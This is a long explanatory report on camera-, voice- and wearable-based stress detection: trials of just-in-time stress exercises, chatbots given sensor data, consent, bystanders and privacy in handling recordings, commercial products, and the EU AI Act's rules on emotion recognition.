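An alert usually comes with a suggested exercise, such as a minute of slow breathing. If people feel calmer afterwards, the exercise may have helped, but stress also tends to fall after an alert whatever they do, because the software picks out moments when stress is temporarily high.

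A micro-randomised trial can separate these effects by randomising moments instead of people. Each time the software detects stress, it randomly offers or withholds the exercise, and it does the same at moments when it detects none. Suppose stress falls by 0.5 points after detected moments with the exercise and by 0.4 points without it. The exercise then accounts for 0.1 points of the fall. If it has the same effect at other times, the detector has added nothing, and offering the exercise on a timer would work just as well.

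None of the trials below used this full design. The one closest to webcam monitoring involved 43 employees of a large technology company. *Toward Tailoring Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention Systems for Workplace Stress Reduction* (Suh, Howe and colleagues, 2024) describes desktop software that averaged five signals into a stress score: emails received, meetings that day, how much of the working day had passed, heart rate and facial expression. Frowning raised the score and smiling lowered it. The software compared this score and the workers' own stress ratings with their first-week averages. When stress seemed high, a chatbot offered an exercise lasting less than five minutes.

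Over four weeks, the workers received 1,585 prompts and completed 563 exercises, or 36%. They rated their stress before and after 521 of the exercises. Their ratings fell after 150 and stayed the same or rose after 371.

The workers' average stress rating before an exercise was only 2.14 on a scale from 1 to 5. This suggests that many prompts reached people who were not very stressed, although the most stressed workers may have ignored theirs. Some of the 150 falls would probably have happened without an exercise, but the study had no comparison moments to show how many. Prompts were most likely just after workers had rated their own stress, so their timing can't be attributed to the face and heart measurements.

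These workers belonged to a larger study of 86 people, which compared prompted exercises with ones that workers had scheduled themselves. *Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems* (Howe, Morshed and colleagues, 2022) reports that the prompted group completed significantly more exercises. Stress reduction did not differ significantly between the groups, either right after an exercise or over the whole study. The prompts seem to have worked as reminders, and prompts at random times might have done the same.

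### Prompts at random times

The most informative comparison with random timing used portable ECGs, so it is only indirect evidence about cameras. *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger, 2025) reports two trials, one with 60 people and one with 50. Researchers first recorded each person for a day to learn how their RMSSD, a measure of beat-to-beat variation, usually changed with movement. For the next three days, a phone prompted people at random times and also when, for 13 of the past 28 minutes, their RMSSD had been clearly lower than their movement would predict. After each prompt, people in the first trial breathed slowly for a minute, while those in the second spent a minute attending to either their breath or a nearby object.

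Felt stress fell by 0.12 points on a five-point scale in the first trial and by 0.07 in the second. Timing made no detectable difference in either trial. In the first, the falls after triggered and random prompts differed by 0.02 points (p = 0.82). The paper gives no confidence interval for that difference, but the p-value implies one of roughly plus or minus 0.2 points. The trial could therefore have missed a benefit from timing as large as the fall in stress itself. The estimate is imprecise partly because 40 of the 60 people never received a triggered prompt. In the second trial, 44 of 50 people received one, and timing still made no detectable difference.

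Timing did affect heart rate variability (RMSSD). In the ten minutes after the exercise, RMSSD rose about 13% more after triggered prompts than after random ones in the first trial (95% confidence interval 7% to 17%) and about 9% more in the second (6% to 13%). It had started about 30% lower before triggered prompts, so some rebound was likely. Schwerdtfeger and colleagues checked similar low periods without a prompt and found a smaller recovery. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because some of those periods fell in the hour after an earlier alert, when the phone sent no prompts, and may have been longer spells of low variability, which would be slower to recover.

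Neither trial included prompts without an exercise, so even the small fall in felt stress could partly come from asking people the same questions twice within a few minutes.

A camera would do worse than these ECGs because its RMSSD readings are far less accurate. In the webinar *Developing just in time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) to counter stress*, Schwerdtfeger calls using physiological triggers in the field "premature", even with ECGs.

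Larger studies may not settle the question of timing. *Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses* describes a planned randomised trial with 213 participants, which compares personally timed exercises plus standard educational material with the material alone. The trial can show whether the whole package helps, but any benefit could come from the exercises regardless of when people do them. Other researchers avoid passive detection. The app that Oba, Takano and colleagues (2025) tested in *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises* assesses users' psychological state and then prompts an exercise. Kunas, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Personalized Mobile Health Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Occupational Stress Management*, still describe a "notable paucity" of phone programs that use real-time data to time their support.

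### When a correct alert comes at a bad time

Even a perfect detector could prompt people when they can't use its advice. In Suh and colleagues' study, each extra meeting around the time of a prompt cut the odds of completing the exercise by 38%. Prompts that workers had postponed to a time of their choice had 77% higher odds of success than those timed by the software. However, people who postpone a prompt may be more motivated.

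*On the receptivity of employees to just in time self tracking* (2021) describes the same problem in 17 employees who used a stress app for two weeks. Negative emotions seemed to make them less receptive to messages, even though they considered the messages relevant. The study was small, but the finding is plausible.

If people are least willing to act when they are most stressed, more accurate stress detection could reduce the number of exercises they complete. A prompt sent half an hour later might be more useful, even though it is less precisely timed.

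### Harms from wrong alerts and from silence

The harms documented in these studies are mild. Many prompts were a nuisance that people ignored. The workers in Suh and colleagues' study completed an exercise after only about a third of their prompts, and the students in Bögemann and colleagues' study answered 43% of the questionnaires and completed 43% of the exercises. People answered 69% and 60% of prompts in Schwerdtfeger and colleagues' two trials. None of the trials was designed to measure how a wrong alert affects someone, so the more serious harms below are plausible but not documented.

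A false stress alert may lead someone who feels fine to look for a reason they are stressed. If the search makes them tense, their heart rate may rise, and the next reading will appear to confirm the first. Frequent checking could also teach people to consult the app before trusting their own judgement. People who already worry about their health seem most at risk, and they may also be among the keenest users. It is just as plausible that users will learn to ignore an app that is wrong seven times a day.

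A check with no alert can give false reassurance. In the crisis example, 99.97% of checks with no alert are of people who aren't in crisis, but so are 99.9% of all checks. One in five checks during a crisis would produce no alert. Because errors cluster, some people may never get one, such as a user on a beta-blocker whose heart rate barely responds to stress. A friend or manager who sees a row of calm scores might then decide not to ask how the person is.

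**Unneeded escalation.** If a service checked each of its 1,000 users 40 times a day, and one user was in crisis all day, the illustrative detector would raise about 8,000 alerts, of which 32 would concern that person. If staff spent five minutes on each alert, the service would need about 84 people working eight-hour shifts.

If errors were independent, the person in crisis would be easy to find, with 32 alerts against about eight for each other user. But if one user in 50 had a face, voice or medicine that caused constant false alarms, 20 people would look the same as the one who needed help. Police might visit some of them, or someone might call their families, which can be frightening and can discourage people from seeking help later.

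Sharma and colleagues counted the false messages their scream detector would have sent to users' friends, but did not study how such messages affect the people involved.

### Passing the score to a chatbot

Some newer systems give the stress estimate to a chatbot, which can ask questions before it offers advice. The press article *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) presents one of these, UbiMyTherapist, as an assistant that detects distress and offers support before the user asks. The University of Ottawa's press release, *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*, quotes the system's developer, Karim Al Ghoul, as saying the results confirmed that "real-time emotional context makes a real difference".

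In the evaluation for the doctoral thesis *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution* (Al Ghoul, 2026), 24 volunteers played a student before exams, someone grieving for a friend or someone with borderline personality disorder. A volunteer's own pulse would not have reflected the character's emotions, so Al Ghoul gave each character 30 days of simulated emotion records. The evaluation therefore did not test real-time emotional context. The volunteers used a version that answered typed messages and sent no alerts.

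Each volunteer tried four versions, all built on GPT-4o, a language model now several generations old. Five therapists and counsellors also rated transcripts from three of the volunteers. All scores are out of 5.

| Version | Volunteers: felt like therapy | Volunteers: empathy | Professionals: overall therapeutic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.25 | 1.63 | 1.6 |
| With instructions to act as a therapist | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.1 |
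| Plus passages from a therapy textbook | 3.92 | 4.04 | 2.7 |
| Plus personal history and emotion records | 4.50 | 4.58 | 3.2 |

The instructions made the biggest difference. The last version added the character's history and the emotion records at the same time, so the evaluation can't show whether the emotion records contributed anything. The chatbot may have seemed more personal just because it had the character's background.

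The order of testing could have affected the volunteers' scores too. They always tested GPT-4o alone third, and 16 of the 24 tested the full version last. Only the full version asked for a username, which hinted that it was the personalised one. The professionals, who read transcripts, rated the full version almost the same as GPT-4o with instructions. The evaluation is reasonable evidence that people liked the conversations, but it did not measure stress detection, any change in the users' stress or the response to a real emergency.

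*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that used real body data, from a smart ring rather than a camera. For four weeks, 30 adults used this chatbot, which received summaries of their sleep, activity and heart measurements, and another 30 used one that remembered only past conversations. Scores on a 40-point stress questionnaire fell about 2.3 points more in the ring group (95% confidence interval: 4.8 points more to 0.1 points less), but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not assign people at random, and the ring group started out more stressed, so its scores had more room to fall on their own.

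A chatbot can turn a vague measurement into a persuasive explanation. In one of the study's conversations, a participant felt guilty about a few unproductive days. The ring had recorded more activity and less recovery, and the chatbot replied that it made sense that "your mindset feels more fragile right now". The participant then explained that they had spent the energy travelling with a partner. The measurements were right and the chatbot's explanation may have been comforting, but it had interpreted the effects of a holiday as stress. Other participants reported outright misreadings.

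Professionals have mixed views of such systems. Some of those Al Ghoul consulted thought that body data could help clients notice triggers between sessions. Others worried that clients would feel "measured", or would stop seeking help if the chatbot misunderstood them. These are informed opinions about what might happen, not records of harm. In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management*, Dongre, Neupane and colleagues (2026) also sought expert opinion. They showed a working app to 15 mental-health experts to find design problems, but did not test whether it helps users.

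### What a safe response needs

Given these error rates, a stress score alone should lead only to a question. Asking "Your readings have changed. How are you feeling?" does less damage when the score is wrong than telling users "You are stressed", and their answer is better evidence than the score. Limiting how often prompts appear also helps. Suh and colleagues' software sent at most four prompts a day, at least two hours apart, and let workers postpone them.

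The app also needs a way to reach a person that doesn't depend on the score, such as a button that is always visible, so that users the detector misses can still ask for help. The contact must have agreed to respond, and users need to know when that person is available. An unread inbox is worse than no contact, because the user may wait for a reply instead of calling someone else.

An app should be just as plain about its limits in an emergency. It can state, during setup and beside every score, that it does not detect suicidal thoughts, that nobody is watching the readings for emergencies, and which number to call. If a user types that they are thinking of harming themselves, the app should respond to those words, even if the readings indicate low stress. Shimgekar and colleagues designed their chatbot to switch to crisis guidance in this situation, but they excluded people with a clinical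 diagnosis or substantial distress, so their study is a weak test of that feature.

Users need a way to correct the score. Shimgekar and colleagues instructed their chatbot to prioritize a person's own account when it differed from the data, which is a sensible default. A correction should also change the stored record, or the false reading will remain in the user's history and distort later baselines.

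Users' corrections can themselves bias the app. If it asks for feedback only after an alert, the answers will identify false alarms but never missed stress, and training on them will tend to make the app send fewer alerts. To find the missed cases, it also has to ask people how they feel at random moments when it has detected nothing.

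## Consent, bystanders and the handling of recordings

People care more about who receives an estimate of their feelings than about which sensor produced it. Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, surveyed 685 US adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants rated their comfort, from 0 to 100, with an employer or a healthcare provider "using a computer program to automatically detect your emotional states". One sample of 300 was nationally representative by age, sex and race. The other 385 participants were people of colour, had experienced mental illness or belonged to a gender minority.

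Average comfort was about 33 for employers and 50 for healthcare providers in both samples. Analysing speech or text instead of facial images raised comfort by only 3 to 5 points. The survey combined speech with text, so it doesn't show how people feel about microphones alone.

Comfort also varied with the purpose. The table shows the changes in the representative sample, compared with the general purpose of giving the employer or provider insights into well-being.

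| Purpose | Employer | Healthcare provider |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a risk of harm to others | +6.4 | −0.3 |
| Estimating the mental health of a group | +2.6 | −4.3 |
| Alerting the employer or provider when someone needs support | +0.3 | −3.9 |
| Estimating one person's mental health | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| Developing a chatbot therapist | +1.7 | −7.9 |

Changes smaller than 2 points could be due to chance. Trust was more strongly linked to comfort than any of these purposes was. People who differed by 50 points in how much they trusted their employer with sensitive information differed by about 27 points in comfort, on average.

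The manuscript also describes people as less comfortable with these systems in healthcare than at work, which seems to contradict the averages. That claim is based on predictions for a hypothetical person with no trust in their provider. On average, patients were more comfortable than workers, but they were hardly enthusiastic, even though every scenario assumed that they had consented and that the data would stay confidential.

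### Groups with more to fear

A second US survey of nearly 600 people found that comfort was low in all 11 settings, including education, and highest in healthcare. Disabled people were less comfortable than others, according to *Feeling unheard* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2025). The article's opening also lists "minorities" among the less comfortable groups, but it later reports that people of colour were more comfortable than white people in most settings. Roemmich and Andalibi also found that Black participants were 6 to 11 points more comfortable than white participants after adjustment for trust and other factors. In their second sample, trans and non-binary people were about 15 points less comfortable than men with emotion detection in healthcare, although this group had only 44 participants.

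Some patients who had struggled to get doctors to take their mental health seriously thought a computer's estimate might support their account.

People with psychosis may have a particular reason to fear monitoring, because their illness can involve believing that someone is watching them. Zhang, Eisner and colleagues (2026), in *Service Users' Views on Digital Remote Monitoring for Psychosis*, asked 309 people in the UK how comfortable they felt with researchers passively collecting information about their "feelings, behaviors, general health, or whereabouts". About 43% were comfortable, 24% uncomfortable and 18% unsure, while 15% did not answer. Twelve percent named paranoia or suspicion of technology as a barrier to owning or using a smartphone. The survey probably overstates acceptance, because people who distrust technology are less likely to join a study about it.

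Purpose also mattered to this group. In the interviews for *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse*, 25 of 58 people had minimal concerns, but some of them accepted monitoring only for "the right purposes". Zhang and colleagues asked people about barriers to using apps, and 59% worried that services might use apps as an excuse to replace face-to-face care.

There is less evidence on clinicians, but the professionals consulted about the therapy chatbot described in the previous section disagreed about using body data.

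### Accepting the measurement but not the camera

Roque and Felt (2025), in *Acceptability of Active and Passive Data Collection Methods for Mobile Health Research*, asked 1,489 US adults which data they would provide for research. Heart-rate monitors were among the most acceptable sensors, while cameras facing a car's driver and sensors that track people's location around the home were among the least. Measuring pulse with a camera therefore collects data that many people would share, but with a kind of sensor that many would refuse.

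Participants were also very willing to answer daily questions about stress, mood and emotions. Many people may prefer answering these questions to being filmed, though developers often present passive monitoring as a way to spare people the questions.

### What people do when asked

What people say in a survey that they would do can differ greatly from what they do. *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults* describes a survey of 2,086 older adults that asked smartphone owners to share activity data from their phones. Of these owners, 606 agreed and went straight to the donation process, but only 256 completed it. Reluctance does not explain the whole gap, since 98 people started the process but did not manage to finish it.

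Enrolment figures also depend heavily on whom researchers count. In *Investigating Intervention Components and Exploring States of Receptivity for a Smartphone App*, a study of an activity app, researchers invited 30,000 customers of a health insurer. Of these, 382 consented and 274 (0.9% of those invited) installed the app. Among 191 people who explained why they had declined, 18% were unwilling to share sensor data. By contrast, 191 of 192 eligible people consented in *Acceptability of Personal Sensing Among People With Alcohol Use Disorder*, and 169 returned a week later to enrol, all of whom agreed to share their location, call records and the content of their text messages. People who have already come forward for a study are much more willing than the public, so a high consent rate among them is weak evidence of how many people would accept a product.

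Dropout after enrolment also varies. *Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults*, a phone study, projected a loss of 7% to 18.5% of participants each month. In *Engagement With mHealth COVID-19 Digital Biomarker Measurements in a Longitudinal Cohort Study*, only 149 of the 2,524 people who had agreed to use an app, about 6%, withdrew within six months. People can forget that an app is running, so staying enrolled doesn't prove that they still consent.

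None of these five studies tested stress monitoring from video or speech. The closest comparison is the three-month webcam study described earlier, in which only 28 of 46 workers supplied usable data, partly for technical reasons.

### Why one agreement is not enough

A phone that checks for stress 40 times a day would make about 14,600 estimates in the year after its owner tapped "agree". The owner can't foresee what those estimates will reveal, which might include a rise in stress before every visit to a particular relative. If the company keeps the recordings, later software could search them for signs of depression or illness. Most of Roque and Felt's participants were uncomfortable with researchers keeping their data indefinitely for purposes not yet known.

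People's circumstances also change after they consent. Someone may agree to monitoring while well and find it frightening during a psychotic episode, or agree under a trusted manager who then leaves. Some people never understood the request. In interviews for the COVID-19 app study, people who had not joined said they had missed the invitation or misread it, and people who agree may misread invitations just as easily.

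Refusing can also have consequences. Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, held discussions in which 15 people, including managers, researchers and software developers, imagined that their employer had introduced Amellio, a fictional well-being app that collects data through a work device and a wearable sensor. Using it was optional, but managers encouraged it. The discussions suggested that an employer's power over workers can make a formal choice meaningless. Because the sample was small and recruited largely through personal contacts, the study can explain why workers might feel pressured but not how many do.

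People can feel pressured to consent even when no one threatens them. *TILES-2018, a longitudinal physiologic and behavioral data set of hospital workers* reports that hospital leaders emailed staff about a ten-week sensing study, and that a lead researcher texted people who had shown interest but not finished signing up. These are ordinary recruitment methods, but an email from hospital leaders is harder for staff to ignore than a poster. Students may fear that refusing will make them look as if they have something to hide, and patients may fear losing access to care.

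Workers who can't comfortably refuse monitoring may change their behaviour instead. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi warn in *Emotion AI at Work* (2023) that emotion monitoring can enforce an employer's expectation that staff look happy when they are sad. The workplace software described in the previous section lowered its stress score when people smiled, so a worried employee could learn to smile at the webcam. The employer would get worse data, and the worker would have to manage their expression as well as their work.

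### Consent that people can change

Chowdhary and colleagues' focus groups used five conditions for meaningful consent: it should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Planned Parenthood, a US reproductive-health organisation, had set out these conditions for sexual consent. A long notice with one "agree" button may inform people, but it does little to meet the other four.

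Specific consent means a separate choice for each use. A person might let an app estimate their pulse but not analyse their voice, or show them a score but not send it to a clinician. The app would need separate permissions, each off by default, to share data with an employer, use it for research or train new models on it. Stanford HAI's *What Your Phone Knows Could Help Scientists Understand Your Health* (2026) describes a phone-research system in which participants acknowledge each type of data, how often the app collects it and how researchers will use it.

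The same app has a conspicuous pause button for moments such as a private chat. A pause button needs more care at work, because a manager who sees that someone paused during a particular meeting learns something about them. The log should show a pause the same way as any other missing reading. Everyday webcam monitoring already has so many gaps that a few more would hardly stand out.

A visible indicator helps remind people that they are being recorded. A camera light shows that the camera is on, but not whether the software is estimating stress or who will receive the result, so the app needs to display that information too.

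Apps could also ask for consent again after a few months, and whenever they start to share data with a new recipient or estimate something new. Asking too often causes "consent fatigue", where people agree just to dismiss the message. If the user doesn't answer a renewal request, monitoring should stop.

The best protection for people who refuse monitoring is an equally good service without it. This may be easy for stress exercises, since in the trials in the previous section, timing prompts by body signals did not detectably reduce felt stress. An employer could offer the same exercises on a timer without learning who had declined the camera.

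### People who never agreed

Consent from a device's owner does not cover everyone within range of its camera or microphone. A laptop at a kitchen table can film a partner or child in the background. A phone that monitors speech for stress can record visitors and the other person on a speakerphone call.

Some studies deliberately analyse other people's speech. *Smartphone-Detected Ambient Speech and Self-Reported Measures of Anxiety and Depression* looked for links between participants' mental health and all the words their phones picked up, including those of people they were talking to and speakers on television. The scream detector described earlier goes further and sends the audio to the user's friends when it detects distress, so a false alarm could send them part of someone else's private conversation.

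Bystanders can also make the score wrong. If a colleague leans into view or a child borrows the laptop, the software may add their pulse or expression to the owner's record. It can avoid this by checking that each face or voice belongs to the owner, but then it has to store a template that identifies the owner. It also still has to process the bystander's face or voice briefly to reject it.

Collecting less is often safer. Software can use a headset microphone, discard all video outside the owner's face, and stop recording when a second face appears. Using scripted speech, as in the sentence-reading app described earlier, avoids most of the problem. Software that needs everyday speech should stay off during calls unless everyone on the call has agreed.

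Even with these measures, stress scores can reveal information about bystanders. For example, a log might show that someone's stress rises whenever their partner comes home, even if the camera never filmed the partner.

### From the sensor to deletion

At each step from recording to features to score, the software can discard the earlier material, store it or send it elsewhere.

Sending all of the recorded video reveals the most. In the Google study of passive heart-rate monitoring, Liao and colleagues collected an average of 231 eight-second face videos per person per day, or about 31 minutes of footage. All participants had consented, and the researchers needed the footage to test their software. But only 43% of the face videos in the everyday test gave a valid heart rate, so more than half of the videos collected by a product that worked the same way would not benefit the user.

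| What leaves the device | What the recipient may still learn |
|---|---|
| Video and sound | Identity, words, other people, the surroundings and whatever future software can extract |
| Learned voice or face representations | Identity, age, gender or accent |
| Facial landmarks and action units | Face shape, expressions and habitual movements |
| Beat times | Signs of a heart condition or medicine, and possibly a distinctive personal pattern |
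| Scores with times | When the software judged the person to be stressed and, with a calendar, who was there |

Removing names from stored features does not make them anonymous. A company might use a neural network to turn each user's voice into a set of numbers and store those. Someone with a named recording of a user, such as a conference talk, could run it through the same network and look for the closest match. None of the stress-detection studies covered here reports how often such a match would succeed with the features it uses.

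*Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) reviewed 62 papers that proposed technical ways to protect privacy in emotion recognition. Some developers replaced face images with landmarks or action units because they considered these less identifying. Others warned that models can still infer personal information that developers have tried to hide, because a network trained to recognise one thing may learn to recognise others.

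Software that runs on the device can calculate a score from a few seconds of video and then delete the frames, so the recording is never sent. Developers can still improve the model through federated learning, in which each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. Those changes can sometimes reveal something about the training data, so federated learning reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it.

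Deleting a recording completely is difficult because backups, features, scores and a model trained on them may remain after the original video is gone. About 70% of Roque and Felt's participants expected to be able to delete all the data they gave to a study, and 65% wanted to delete particular types. A company that is honest with users would list what its delete button removes. Deleting recordings does not undo any model training already done with them, so the company would have to retrain the model without them.

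### When only the score is left

Even perfect on-device processing does not prevent misuse of the stress score. An employer could use it in a performance review, or an advertiser could target people when they seem stressed, without seeing a face. A controlling partner who knows the phone's passcode could read the log.

Developers have paid much less attention to this risk. In Chowdhary and colleagues' review, 39 of the 62 papers described the recordings or other input data as sensitive, but only six discussed the nature of the emotional estimate. Many treated privacy as data security, which does not prevent misuse by a company or manager with permission to see the result.

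Group averages only partly protect individuals' privacy. Suppose a manager sees an average stress score of 40 for a team of five. One person goes on holiday, and the average for the other four is 35. If their scores haven't changed, the absent person's score was 5 × 40 − 4 × 35 = 60. To prevent this, a system could report only on large groups and avoid updating the average each time someone joins or leaves.

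Deleting the video also makes a wrong score harder to challenge, because nobody can check whether the room was dark or the person was laughing. The device could instead keep a short record of quality measures, such as the light level, the amount of movement and the share of usable frames. The user could then show that a reading was unreliable without keeping the footage.

Limiting who can receive the score and what they can do with it gives stronger protection. The safest default is to keep the score on the device, show it only to the user, and delete it after a period the user chooses.

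### Testing fairness without collecting everyone's details

A company that doesn't know its users' race, gender or disability can't tell whether its software fails some groups more often. If Liao and colleagues had not recorded skin tone, they would have seen the overall success rate but missed the large gap between the groups with the lightest and darkest skin.

Collecting details such as disability and ethnicity from every user would create a new risk, since a leaked file could link them to a record of stress. Some users would also withhold this information. Estimating their race or disability from the video would be worse, because the estimates would be inaccurate and would override their decision not to disclose.

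Testing on paid volunteers is the clearest solution. If a company tested its software on a varied group of volunteers, as Liao and colleagues did, ordinary users would not have to disclose anything. But the volunteers give up a lot of privacy for everyone else's benefit, and a fair test needs many of them from groups that already face discrimination. They deserve strict limits on the reuse of their recordings and a firm date for deleting them.

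Tests on volunteers can't reveal every problem that appears after launch. To allow checks to continue, users could choose to give their details to an independent organisation, which would store them separately from the company's records. The company would send the organisation error data labelled with random codes, and the organisation would return only results for large groups.

Some developers use synthetic faces to avoid collecting real ones. Synthetic faces may help with training, but a fairness test still needs real people, because a synthetic face has no real heartbeat and there is no person behind it to report feeling stressed.

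Another option is to add random noise to sensitive answers before they leave the phone. Suppose an app asks whether the user has a disability. It sends the true answer half the time and a random "yes" or "no" the other half, so nobody can be sure that any particular "yes" is true. If 50 of 1,000 users are disabled, the company would receive about 275 "yes" answers, only about 38 of them from disabled people.

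That makes unequal treatment very hard to see. If the software detected stress in 40% of stressed disabled users and 70% of other stressed users, the 30-point gap would shrink to less than 4 points between those recorded as "yes" and "no". The company could correct for the noise statistically, but with so few disabled users the result would be very uncertain. Noise therefore works better for comparing large groups, such as men and women. For small groups, such as people with facial paralysis, a dedicated study with volunteers would give a more reliable answer without requiring every user to disclose a disability.

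## Products in use and the law

Companies already sell stress and distress scores based on faces and voices. Which rules apply depends mainly on what the maker claims the score means and who receives it.

### Three products and their evidence

GlowPulse, the Mac app described in the opening section, offers consumers a 30-second stress check. None of the validation studies covered earlier tested it, and Nasser and colleagues propose a minimum of two minutes for measuring heart rate variability.

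NuraLogix, a Canadian company, markets a similar scan called Anura to insurers and health services. The scan uses about 30 seconds of face video to estimate pulse, breathing and a "mental stress index" that draws on heart rate variability. Agreement with an ECG would support the accuracy of the pulse reading but not of the index.

No regulator is known to have cleared either product's stress score as a medical measurement. Clearance to measure pulse would not cover the stress score. In 2021, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised camera software from the British company Oxehealth to measure pulse and breathing rates, but not stress.

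The third product, Kintsugi Voice, came closest to a medical decision, though for depression and anxiety rather than stress. In slides on the FDA's website, Kintsugi describes software that looks for signs of both conditions in 20 seconds of speech. The company's published evidence is narrower, because *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* tested the first version on at least 25 seconds of speech, and only for moderate to severe depression. The software detected about 71% of people who scored above the cut-off on a self-report questionnaire and wrongly flagged about 26% of the others.

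In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients were depressed, those rates would produce about 71 correct flags and 239 false ones, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct. That could be acceptable if a flag led only to a short questionnaire, but not if it went straight into a medical record as a finding.

For its FDA application, Kintsugi ran a separate study that compared the software with a structured clinical interview, a stronger reference than a questionnaire. The company applied through the De Novo route, which is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market.

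Kintsugi announced on 11 February 2026 that it was closing its commercial business, according to AI Directory's *Kintsugi shuts down opens depression detection voice AI public domain*. Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, reports that the company had failed to secure clearance in time. In its farewell statement, Kintsugi says it spent $30 million and "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance". A reader could easily take this to mean that it received the clearance, but it never did.

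Kintsugi ran out of time to complete the FDA's review, but the FDA did not find that its software doesn't work. The company released most of its technology as open source, so other developers can now build on a model that never completed the review. They may not need FDA clearance if they sell it as a wellness tool.

### Europe's ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(f), quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), covers selling such a system for this purpose as well as using it. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies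 in the workplace* (2025).

Consent is not one of the exceptions, so an employer can't avoid the ban by asking staff to sign a form. Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller firms.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret "workplace" broadly in the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. The term includes home offices and video calls, and the ban protects job applicants, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. A call centre may not use webcams and voice analysis to track its workers' emotions, though the ban does not stop it from analysing customers' voices. Employers also may not use software to infer a team's emotional tone from video calls, even to prevent conflict.

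In education, using the same camera can be legal or illegal depending on what the software infers. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but the ban applies if the software also detects anxiety. Students can use an emotion-reading language app in their own time, but their school can't require them to.

The Commission limits the exception for therapeutic use to medical devices with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. Even then, the employer has to show that the monitoring is strictly necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. The employer also may not reuse the data for another purpose.

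The Commission states that the exceptions do not cover general monitoring of stress at work, or software meant to detect burnout or depression there. An employer might be able to monitor someone who handles dangerous machines or chemicals, where high stress poses a specific danger. These limits make the staff screening that Benoit recommends very hard to do legally in the EU if it relies on faces or voices.

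According to the European Commission's transparency guidelines (2026), the EU AI Act does not cover AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Scientists could still run a study like Morshed and colleagues' in Europe, subject to ethics and data-protection rules, but an employer could not keep using the software afterwards.

### Is stress an emotion?

The EU AI Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Its examples of emotions include anger, shame and excitement, but not stress. It excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue", so the definition does not cover software that warns lorry drivers when they are falling asleep.

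The Commission's guidelines treat stress as covered by the ban, at least in practice. They rule stress monitoring out of the exceptions, and there would be little reason to do so if the ban didn't apply to it. However, one of the Commission's examples describes an employer "measuring anxiety based on measured stress levels". In that example, anxiety is the emotion and stress is the measurement used to infer it, which leaves some room to argue that stress itself isn't covered.

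The answer depends on which of the opening section's three meanings of stress applies. Felt stress is close to the emotions on the list. A bodily response, such as a fast pulse, looks more like a physical state. Software trained on task labels, such as FUSE, arguably infers only that someone is doing a demanding task. A vendor could try to exploit these differences by renaming its stress monitor a "physiological load monitor".

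Avoiding the ban by giving what a product measures a new name would be risky. The Commission wants "emotion" read broadly and warns companies not to evade the ban by calling emotions "attitudes". A new name would probably not help if the maker trained the product on people's own stress ratings, or if managers see a label such as "tense". A monitor that showed only heart rate would be easier to defend, unless someone used it to judge how workers felt.

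The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, employers are safest assuming that scoring stress from a person's face or voice is illegal.

This ban also depends on the type of data used. The Commission counts heartbeats, voices, facial expressions and typing patterns as possible sources of biometric data, but not the content of written text. A chatbot that infers distress only from typed words is therefore outside the ban, though the ban could apply if the chatbot also analyses the user's tone of voice.

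### European duties outside work and education

Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but "high-risk", which brings duties to manage risks, check the training data, document the system and allow human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) class as high-risk, for example, a smartwatch that infers mood from voice or heart rate, even if only the wearer sees the result. A phone app that scores stress from face video is very similar.

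Calling stress a health condition instead of an emotion may not avoid these duties. The draft also classifies systems as high-risk if they use biometric data to sort people by inferred health information, such as the stage of a disease judged from how they walk. An app that sorts people into "stressed" and "not stressed" could fall under that rule. The distinction would matter a great deal to employers, though, because the workplace ban covers only emotion recognition.

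The high-risk duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI that is part of certain regulated products |

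The last row includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review. A medical device that also recognises emotions could fall under both high-risk dates, and the earlier one would then presumably apply.

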